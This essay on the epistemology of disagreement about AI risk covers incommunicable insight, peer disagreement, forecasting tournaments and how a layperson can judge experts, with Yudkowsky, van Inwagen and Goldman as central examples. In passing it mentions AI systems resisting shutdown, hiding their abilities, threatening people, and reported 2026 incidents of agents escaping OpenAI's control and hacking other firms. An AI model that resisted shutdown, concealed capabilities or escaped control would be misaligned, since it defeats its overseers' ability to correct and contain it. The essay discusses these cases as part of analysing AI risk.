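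Another commenter replies that this is probably the explanation, but that long, complicated arguments about how the future will go are still usually wrong. The commenter wonders whether training in philosophy teaches people this, because philosophy is full of arguments that convince the people who make them and hardly anyone else. Both commenters seem to be right. The length of an argument for AI risk isn't a sign of bad faith, but a good reason for the length doesn't make the argument more reliable. Arguments for worry may also be only slightly longer in practice than arguments for optimism. On the podcast, Koçak and colleagues found an average of 5.85 premises behind worried conclusions about AI and 5.47 behind optimistic ones.

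People who distrust long arguments can still be persuaded by evidence. The sceptics would have raised their estimates considerably if AI systems had shown dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown, in real tests. Evidence can also show which side forecast other things better. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030. By 2025, according to Kestin and Soares, AI systems had shown they could win one. Both groups were too cautious, the superforecasters more so. That gives a sceptic some reason to rethink how fast AI will improve, although not how hard it is to align.

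The explanation closest to pessimism is that readers lack concepts the argument needs. Yudkowsky, who also wrote "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster, described this problem in 2007. He used the term "inferential distance" for the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker is trying to explain. He thinks people expect this distance to be short, so a speaker who isn't understood goes back one step when he needs to go back five, and the listener decides the speaker is talking nonsense.

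Speakers also leave steps out. Koçak and colleagues judged that 76% of the conclusions about AI on the podcast depended on at least one unstated premise, and that about a third of the speakers' causal claims were left unstated. A listener who shares the speaker's background fills in the missing steps without noticing. The woman who is thinking of films may fill them in by assuming that robots want revenge.

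Field's survey suggests that even specialists may lack some of the concepts. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21% said they knew it at least fairly well. Those who knew more about it were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with AI safety research than from disagreement with its premises.

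That is possible, but the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was small (0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The sample also included AI safety researchers, who know these terms and are worried about the risks. More importantly, 51% of respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is more or less what instrumental convergence predicts. Many of them must have had the idea without knowing its name. At Harvard, people who had heard more about the arguments weren't significantly more worried before the event than people who had heard less.

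The sceptics in the forecasting project had 80 hours to acquire any missing concepts. One could object that this was still too little. Alexander similarly doubted that even a smart person could absorb the topic during the institute's earlier tournament, which gave it a couple of months of discussion among many other questions. But if no amount of study counts as enough until the reader agrees, the claim that he lacks the concepts can't be proved wrong. Testing it requires some way to tell that a reader has the concepts while he still disagrees.

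Some readers may also avoid agreeing, or hide that they agree, because it could harm their reputation. *Big bang, low bar* reports, for example, that critics in the *Washington Post* thought claims about existential risk "sound closer to a religion than research".

### Restating the other side's case

One way to test whether unconvinced readers understand the argument is to ask them to restate it until the people who believe it are satisfied. The forecasting project tried something like this at the end, when participants listed what they thought were the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics' versions of the case for concern included rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, instrumental convergence, and incentives for companies to be careless. One sceptic apparently complained, in the other side's voice, of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness". Rosenberg and colleagues conclude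 that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and that misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

This is the best evidence against the five-step argument, at least for committed sceptics, but it has gaps. The researchers themselves compared the lists and didn't ask participants whether the other side had represented them correctly. Some participants volunteered that it hadn't. A commenter on the institute's summary also noticed that the sceptics' lists left out the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Participants gave only three arguments each, so the sceptics may have understood this point and thought it weak. They may also have missed it, which would matter because it is the point that would most directly challenge a sceptic who multiplies small probabilities together.

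A stricter test would mix sceptics' restatements with believers' and ask other believers to pick out which ones the sceptics wrote. It would also include new cases, because a person can memorise a good summary, as the son could memorise a table of fires. Suppose a system's only goal was to be switched off. Someone who had only learned that AI systems resist shutdown might say that this one would too. Someone who understood the argument would see that it has no reason to resist, but that it might threaten people until they switched it off. Believers should take the test too, since the man who trusts a famous scientist might do no better than the woman who is thinking of films.

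The results would help to separate the explanations. If most unconvinced readers failed the test, but passed it and came to believe the argument once they were taught the missing concepts, lack of understanding would be a good explanation of why they had been unconvinced. Readers who passed and stayed unconvinced would need a different explanation. Some might be able to name the premise they reject, while others might not but distrust long arguments. Researchers could tell these two groups apart by asking what evidence would change their minds. The test still wouldn't show whether the argument is sound, because people can learn a bad argument well and come to believe it. Researchers could partly control for this by teaching some readers the best case against the risk and seeing whether their views moved just as far the other way.

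People who believe AI is a serious risk also need to be able to restate the sceptics' case. In the forecasting project, the concerned participants recognised that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments are mostly theoretical, and that people have controlled dangerous technologies before. Sceptics also argued that there isn't enough evidence that AI systems would want to harm large numbers of people, and that 2100 may be too soon for AI that could cause extinction, even if it comes eventually. The concerned participants' lists gave little sign of these two points.

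Again, they may have known these points and ranked them lower. New cases would help here too. A believer who grasps LeCun's argument from countermeasures should be able to say why it works better for a flood of AI-written propaganda, which people can notice and respond to, than for a system that hides its abilities until it is too late. She should also be able to say how LeCun would reply, for instance that AI systems will improve gradually enough for people to catch weaker ones hiding things first. The project gave believers less chance to learn this than it gave sceptics to learn the case for concern. The researchers suggested extra reading only to the sceptics, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours on the project, less than half as long as the median sceptic.

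## Whether an insight that cannot be communicated deserves belief

Someone who explains a view as well as he can to an able listener, and still doesn't convince her, may begin to doubt it or decide that he sees something she doesn't. Peter van Inwagen considers the second response in his own case in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?* (1996). He believes that free will is incompatible with determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. David Lewis, a leading philosopher of the time, rejected this belief, although van Inwagen says Lewis understood every argument for it. Van Inwagen's best guess, which he says may be wrong, is that he has an insight "somehow denied to Lewis". He thinks it must be incommunicable, since he has done all he can to communicate it.

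Yudkowsky makes a claim that sounds similar in *AGI Ruin*, his 43-point list from 2022 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He writes that nobody can become a core alignment researcher by reading the list and agreeing with it. Only someone who could have written it unprompted would be "a peer of its author". He says he noticed the difficulties without anyone persuading him they existed, but he can't see how this ability works and doesn't know how to train it into others.

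Van Inwagen can't convey whatever makes his conclusion seem true to him. Yudkowsky does describe the problems, and he expects readers who know the basics to see why they are serious, but he can't teach people to find the problems for themselves.

Yudkowsky has also kept trying to persuade people. He wrote an article for *Time* in 2023, and he and Soares published their book in September 2025. On the book's first anniversary, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026) reviewed what had happened since, including the AI agents that escaped OpenAI's control and broke into other companies' systems, and offered readers 1,000 free copies of the book. People would be unlikely to make these efforts if they thought nobody else could understand the case for AI risk.

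Some sceptics about AI risk appeal to experience that outsiders lack. In 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks told TechCrunch that the famous people who call AI an existential threat don't work in AI themselves. Those who do, he said, know how hard it is to get anything to work well enough to be a product. More recently, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #188* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, regards AI safety as an engineering problem and therefore expects AI companies to solve it. Mowshowitz connects Huang's attitude with his experience of chips, which have to work every time. This is weaker evidence of an appeal to experience than Brooks's own words, because it is a critic's account of where Huang's view comes from.

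In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky describes bright-eyed young scientists who ignore the cynical veterans of their field and then find that their project really is difficult. Brooks, who is such a veteran, draws on much the same lesson, but he applies it to building powerful AI, which makes him less worried. Yudkowsky applies it to making powerful AI safe, which makes him more worried.

### The argument for holding firm

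Pessimism about testimony might seem to support anyone who can't get others to see what he sees. The argument would go like this:

1. Speakers can't hand over their understanding by telling people things.
2. The claimant understands why his conclusion is true.
3. So people may hear his explanation and stay unconvinced even though his conclusion is true.
4. So their staying unconvinced is only weak evidence against him.
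5. So he may hold firm.

Neither van Inwagen nor Yudkowsky argues exactly this way. The first premise is too strong as it stands, but the weak version of pessimism is enough for the argument.

The second premise is a bigger problem. Understanding why is factive, so accepting this premise means assuming that the claimant is right. He can safely say only that it seems to him that he understands.

The step from 3 to 4 is sound for some hearers. Suppose that people with little background stay unconvinced 90% of the time when an explanation is correct and 95% of the time when it is wrong. A claimant who starts out 50% confident and fails to convince one of them should drop only to about 49%, because he would probably have failed either way:

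0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49

Now suppose he explains his insight to an expert, who would stay unconvinced 30% of the time if he were right and 90% if he were wrong. If she is unconvinced, his confidence should drop to 25%. It should also drop to about 25% if he fails to convince twenty unprepared hearers, provided their reactions are independent.

Lewis was as well prepared as a hearer can be. Van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, everything we do follows from the laws of nature and the distant past, and that since neither of these is up to us, what we do isn't up to us either. Lewis replied that people may be able to do things that would have required the laws to be slightly different, even though nobody can break a law. He could restate van Inwagen's argument, work out what followed from it, and say which step he rejected and why. Since Lewis already grasped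 how the argument works, any insight he lacked would have to be an ability to see that the disputed step is true, and pessimism gives no reason to think van Inwagen has that ability.

*Reasonable Disagreement*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a better argument on van Inwagen's behalf. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that van Inwagen was biased, because it couldn't be reasonable to go on disagreeing with someone as clever as Lewis. The post argues that some of philosophers' evidence must be incommunicable, because what they can tell one another doesn't adequately explain why they disagree about many important questions. There is no reason to think they are irrational, and van Inwagen and Lewis have both examined everything they know to be relevant. Each relies partly on insights, or on states with false content that he can't tell apart from insights. Nothing they have said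 to each other has led either to realise that a supposed insight was a mistake, so they can reasonably disagree.

This version doesn't assume that the claimant is right. It also gets some support from the consequences of the alternative, which van Inwagen calls philosophical scepticism, the state of someone who has listened to many philosophical debates and never declared a winner. He points out that the same reasoning would extend to politics. If you think the Syndicalist Party is the last hope of Ruritania, there are well-informed, honest people who think it would ruin the country. If their disagreement obliges you to give up your belief, you will have few political beliefs left. Scientists would have to give up beliefs too. A quantum-gravity theorist once told van Inwagen flatly that superstring theory would come to nothing, while other eminent physicists expected it to provide the framework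 for a century of work.

The argument still has a gap near the beginning. Philosophers might disagree because of their temperaments, their teachers or undetected mistakes, none of which is incommunicable evidence. Even if the gap can be filled, the conclusion is that both van Inwagen and Lewis are reasonable, which gives van Inwagen no reason to think that he is the one with the insight.

### When the other side has an insight too

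In "Reasonable Religious Disagreements" (2007), Richard Feldman imagines that he and a friend with equally good eyesight are looking out of a window at a college quad. Feldman sees the dean standing there, and his friend sees nobody. Neither can show the other his own visual experience. Once each has told the other what he sees, Feldman thinks both should suspend judgement, because something has gone wrong with one of them and neither has any reason to think it is the other.

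Feldman treats private insight the same way. Van Inwagen's insight may be evidence for him, but he also knows that Lewis has what feels like an insight for the opposite view. Learning that someone has evidence for a claim gives you some evidence for it, even if you can't examine theirs. So each man has private evidence for his own view and second-hand evidence for the other's, and he would need a reason to think his own evidence is better in order to keep his view.

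One possible reason is that it simply is better. Lee, Robson and Sinclair report in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence* that Jennifer Lackey takes the right response to disagreement to depend on whether the evidence really supported your original judgement. On a view like this, if the dean is there and Feldman sees him clearly, Feldman might be entitled to keep his belief. This is probably the best hope for someone with a real insight. But Feldman's friend could appeal to the same principle just as sincerely, so it doesn't help either of them find out which one it favours.

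Another reply is that Lewis's disagreement has nothing to do with the subject. The discussion under *Reasonable Disagreement* gives the example of a debate between Lewis and van Inwagen about how objects persist through time. If van Inwagen added "Lewis disagrees" to his premises, the addition would be an "idle cog", because it gives no information about objects or time.

That is true, but it gives van Inwagen evidence about himself. Lee and colleagues call this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about whether you have responded properly to the evidence you already had. In their example, ten people split a restaurant bill. One does a quick calculation and gets £17.88 each, and the other nine, who are just as good at arithmetic, get £17.99. Their answers aren't a premise in any calculation of the bill, but it would be very strange for the first diner to remain as confident as before.

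They also show why pessimism doesn't protect a claimant from this kind of evidence. They discuss moral testimony, and consider the view that a moral judgement is defective unless the person making it understands the reasons for it. Suppose a woman understands the case against eating meat, then learns that other sensible people who know the same arguments reject it. If she becomes less sure, or stops having a view, she hasn't adopted anyone else's moral judgement, so she hasn't ended up with one she doesn't understand. According to Lee and colleagues, the philosopher Fritz thinks that pessimism does count against switching to the other side's view. But if a claimant should become less confident, the fact that his critics couldn't have given him understanding doesn't excuse him from doing so.

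Their example involves peers, people you have no prior reason to think more or less reliable than yourself on the question. A claimant might answer that his critics aren't his peers. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky's standard for a peer is someone who could have written the list unprompted. But a capable researcher who thinks the arguments fail wouldn't write such a list, however good she was. If not writing it counted as proof that she lacked the ability, nobody who disagreed could ever be a peer. The philosopher David Christensen has argued that your reasons for discounting someone's opinion should be independent of the reasoning you disagree about, a requirement Yudkowsky's standard doesn't meet.

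Yudkowsky writes that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, though not necessarily in a hopeful direction, and that the ability to find and fix the mistakes is the same as the ability to write the list. So a critic could show that ability by finding a real mistake. But someone has to judge whether the mistake is real, and if only Yudkowsky can do that, readers must still rely on his judgment.

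He also infers too much from others' silence. Nobody else published such a list in the years before he did, and he takes this as a sign that nobody else could. He allows that some people might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up clearly. But others might have thought that existing work covered the subject, or that several of the points were wrong.

Yudkowsky argued against *Reasonable Disagreement* in the discussion under the post. Its author replied that his examples showed only that some disagreements are unreasonable, and that he was assuming that the rules of probability settle how people should form their beliefs. One of Yudkowsky's points was that many well-known errors of reasoning *feel* reasonable to the people who make them. That applies equally to van Inwagen and to Yudkowsky himself in "AGI Ruin".

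Van Inwagen accepts much of this. He was less concerned with defending his views on free will than with challenging the double standard he saw in people who accuse religious believers of believing things without sufficient evidence. If evidence means only what anyone can examine, such as photographs, meter readings and published arguments, he thinks most philosophical and political beliefs also lack sufficient evidence. If it includes incommunicable insight, he thinks nobody can be confident that religious believers don't have some. He also doubts that anyone would call the political beliefs of both Henry Kissinger and Kim Il-Sung justified. So he thinks insight justifies at most some people's beliefs, and he offers no way to tell whose. According to Andrew Bailey's *Papers by Peter van Inwagen*, van Inwagen returned to the topic of disagreement in "Listening to Clifford's Ghost" (2009) and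 "We're Right, They're Wrong" (2010).

### Whether the claimant can check himself

The experiments on zippers and lectures give a claimant some reason to distrust his feeling that the matter is clear, even if that feeling convinces him he isn't guessing. C. Thi Nguyen gives another in "The Seductions of Clarity" (2021). Nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so people need a rough signal for when to stop, and Nguyen thinks the feeling of clarity often provides it. This usually works well enough, but anything that produces the feeling without the understanding will make people stop too early.

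Conspiracy theories are one of Nguyen's main examples. Someone who accepts one can suddenly explain many unrelated events, and new explanations come easily. Real understanding also feels like being able to make connections and explain new things, so the believer has a close imitation of it. Nguyen also worries about people who design such systems of thought to manipulate others, but a person could convince himself of one without any help.

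Someone who believes that others can't see what he sees has an explanation for their disagreement, and so loses one of the ordinary reasons to reconsider the question. If he feels that everything fits, including their disagreement, he should take that feeling as a reason to check his view rather than to stop inquiring.

If Hills is right, someone who understands a matter can explain it in his own words and work out new cases, so a claim to understand can be checked. Someone who can do neither probably understands less than he thinks. Yudkowsky can explain his view, and he also claims to be able to work out new cases. In MIRI's list he writes that every candidate plan for surviving AI collapses as soon as he points out its holes.

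People who don't share Yudkowsky's view could still test how well he spots flaws in AI safety plans. They could give him and several critics descriptions of past attempts to make AI systems safe, without the outcomes, and ask everyone to predict which attempts failed and how. The attempts would have to be unpublished, so that nobody could remember the answers. If Yudkowsky did much better than the critics, they would have a reason to take his other judgements more seriously. If he did no better, he would have a reason to take those judgements less seriously himself. The result still wouldn't settle whether AI will kill everyone, because a person might be very good at spotting flaws in particular plans and wrong about whether anyone will find a plan without fatal flaws.

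It is harder to check whether someone is a good judge if good judges may be unable to explain their verdicts, as Croce's anti-intellectualists think. We may still be able to check such a person's verdicts against results. People who sort newly hatched chicks by sex reportedly find it hard to say how they do it, but a farmer can see whether they were right once the chicks grow up.

Nobody can wait in the same way to find out whether AI will kill everyone. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky warns against hiring "geniuses" from fields where results come quickly and clearly, because they may do less well in a field without such feedback. This is a good argument, but Yudkowsky works in the same field. If a lack of feedback makes it hard to know whether a brilliant mathematician would be good at alignment, it is just as hard for Yudkowsky to know how good he is. Brooks has had plenty of feedback about robots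 and products, but little about systems that are more capable than people.

Someone who claims an insight he can't communicate isn't entitled to full confidence just because he feels that he sees something, especially once he knows that capable critics feel that they see the opposite. He needs independent evidence that he is better than they are at questions of this kind. Without it, he should be less confident than his insight makes him feel, and much less confident if the critics have shown that they understand his argument.

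But he doesn't have to become one of van Inwagen's sceptics. A supporter of the Syndicalists who is only 60% sure that they would save Ruritania still favours one party and can vote for it. Van Inwagen could have gone on defending his view of free will with moderate confidence, and philosophers would have learned just as much from his arguments. It can even be useful for a few people to work hard on an idea they think is probably wrong, in case it is right.

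### Evidence that is only confidential

Sometimes people can't share their reasons for a claim because they aren't allowed to. An employee of an AI company might have seen test results that she has promised not to disclose. She could truthfully tell outsiders that they would be more worried if they had seen them too. Any competent person who read the results could use them without being taught by her, so she isn't claiming an incommunicable insight, although it sounds as if she is.

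For example, according to Yudkowsky and colleagues, AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July, but OpenAI said little about it in public until the end of July. Outsiders learned only in August that things were worse than the first announcements had suggested. Anyone at OpenAI who knew the details earlier had good evidence that outsiders got only when the reports came out.

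Confidential evidence is easier to check because its holder can show it, under a promise of secrecy, to someone both sides trust. For example, thezvi reports that the White House accord on AI safety, which the major technology companies signed in September 2026, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Such evaluators could tell the public whether an employee's alarm fits the data without publishing the data.

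Evaluators would be less help with a reason that hearers don't grasp, because the claimant has already shown it to everyone. If an evaluator didn't see its force either, someone might say he missed it for the same reason as everybody else. Secrecy also ends when the company publishes or somebody leaks. If the claimant still says years later that he can't show people what he knows, even though nothing forbids him to, he can no longer compare himself with the employee.

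Long experience can be partly communicated. Van Inwagen notes that private experiences and memories aren't necessarily incommunicable. Brooks can describe robots that failed and explain what went wrong with each. Listeners can't inspect his memories, and they may not acquire the sense of difficulty he got from years of such failures. But they can ask whether those failures are relevant to the systems people are building now, and the answer may be different in 2026 from what it was in 2017.

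### What the hearer can go on

A hearer who doesn't share a claimant's insight can't check it for herself, but she can learn from him. In Croce's example, a doctor explains to a patient why acid reflux can make asthma worse. The patient doesn't follow how digestion affects breathing, but he can still come to know from the doctor that reflux is making his asthma worse. So pessimism is no reason to ignore a claimant. The hearer has to decide whether he is likely to be right about something she can't judge herself.

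The patient's case is easy because other doctors would tell him the same thing. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman considers the harder case in which experts disagree. He suggests that a novice can look at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, how people who assess experts rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice may be unable to judge two experts' arguments directly, because she doesn't know whether the premises are true or how much they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can sometimes judge them indirectly, such as by noticing that one expert keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no answer. This is weak evidence, since a quick and confident debater can be wrong.

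Agreement is stronger evidence when people have reached it independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever he says, the agreement of a thousand of them adds nothing to his own word. Goldman and Yudkowsky are closer on this point than one might expect. Yudkowsky doesn't count readers who agree uncritically as his peers, and Goldman wouldn't count their agreement as much additional evidence that Yudkowsky is right. Yudkowsky and colleagues mention praise for the book from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio is a leading AI researcher, so his agreement is some evidence that the book is right. Goldberg and Bannon have helped make the book better known.

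Credentials are less useful here than in medicine, because there is no established profession of predicting what superhuman AI will do. Huang has an obvious financial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use. People who have spent their careers warning about AI also have something to lose if the danger turns out to be small, though perhaps only their reputation. A novice who discounted everyone with a stake in the answer would have few experts left to consult.

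Goldman has most hope for track records. Most people can't tell in advance whether an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse is correct, but on the day anyone can check it by looking up. Forecasts about AI can sometimes be checked this way too. In MIRI's list, Yudkowsky recalls critics asking how he knew that even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes, and says he heard this less after DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did it. The escapes of 2026 also look more like what he had warned about than what people expected when they thought AI would remain an obedient tool.

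Successes like these are some evidence, but the hearer shouldn't let either side choose which forecasts to include. She needs the failures too, and forecasts precise enough that they could have turned out wrong. Successful forecasts also support some parts of the argument more than others. Someone who correctly predicted that AI agents would escape could still be wrong that people can't control a much more capable system. Yudkowsky himself argues that many of the worst problems won't appear until systems are dangerous, and that the first serious failure will kill everyone. If so, the most important forecast can't become part of anyone's track record. A sceptic has a similar problem, because both sides would have predicted that there would be no catastrophe so far.

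Some subjects pass none of these tests. In "Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers" (2020), Nguyen defines a cognitive island as a subject in which only experts can recognise other experts. Non-experts have no test for expertise, either in the subject itself or in a connected one. Car repair isn't an island, because you can see whether the car starts. Judging works of art may be one. A beginner has to use her own undeveloped taste to choose a teacher, and if her taste is bad she may choose a bad teacher, who makes it worse. She then trusts him even more. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He thinks people on an island are in greater danger of this than people elsewhere, though they aren't helpless.

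According to MIRI's list, the field of alignment research can't tell real progress from noise, and its funders can't tell good work from bad unless Yudkowsky evaluates it for them. If that were true, funders would be in trouble whichever expert they picked, including Yudkowsky, because they would have only their own judgement to rely on in choosing him.

Outsiders can probably check some of the subject, because parts of the argument depend on questions they can test, such as how fast AI systems are improving and whether they try to evade control. If there is a question they can't test, it is whether anyone could make a superhuman system safe. A hearer can check how well each side has done on the testable questions and give that record some weight when judging the other one.

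She also has to decide how much weight to give to the bare claim of insight. This depends on how often people make such claims when they are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she starts by giving a conclusion like the claimant's a 10% chance of being true. Suppose also that 90% of those who are right about something like this claim a special insight, and that 60% of those who are wrong do so too. Among 1,000 people with such conclusions, she should expect this:

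| | Claim an insight | Don't claim one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Total | 630 | 370 | 1,000 |

Of the 630 who claim an insight, 90 are right, or about 14%. Nearly everyone who is right makes the claim, but so many of those who are wrong also make it that it raises her estimate only from 10% to 14%. If only 10% of those who are wrong claimed an insight, her estimate would rise to 50%. If they claimed one as often as those who are right, her estimate would stay at 10%.

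Lee and colleagues ask a similar question about strong conviction. Babel is fairly sure that Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, and Able, a historian, says with absolute certainty that he did. The table suggests that whether Babel should become more confident depends on Able. Able's certainty is good evidence if he is seldom so certain and usually right when he is, but very weak evidence if he is certain about everything.

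A rival claim can cancel out the first one. Suppose a sceptic says his experience of building AI gives him the insight that the claimant is wrong, and that people on his side make such claims at the same rates, 90% when they are right and 60% when they are wrong. If the two claims are independent, the hearer is back at 10%, where she was before she heard either of them.

A test could change her mind much more than either claim could. Suppose people who are right about the conclusion pass a test on new cases 80% of the time, and people who are wrong pass it 20% of the time. If the claimant passed, her estimate that he is right would rise from 14% to 40%. (At 14%, the odds are 1 to 6. Passing is four times as likely if he is right, so the odds become 4 to 6.) These numbers are invented too, and a real test might be less informative, since people who are good at new cases can still be wrong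 about the conclusion.

The hearer should believe the claimant if he has shown, in ways she can check, that he is likely to be right, even if she never understands his insight. His claim to have the insight should change her estimate only slightly. If the danger is as serious as human extinction, she might support strong precautions at a probability of 14%, but she would have nearly as much reason to support them at 10%.
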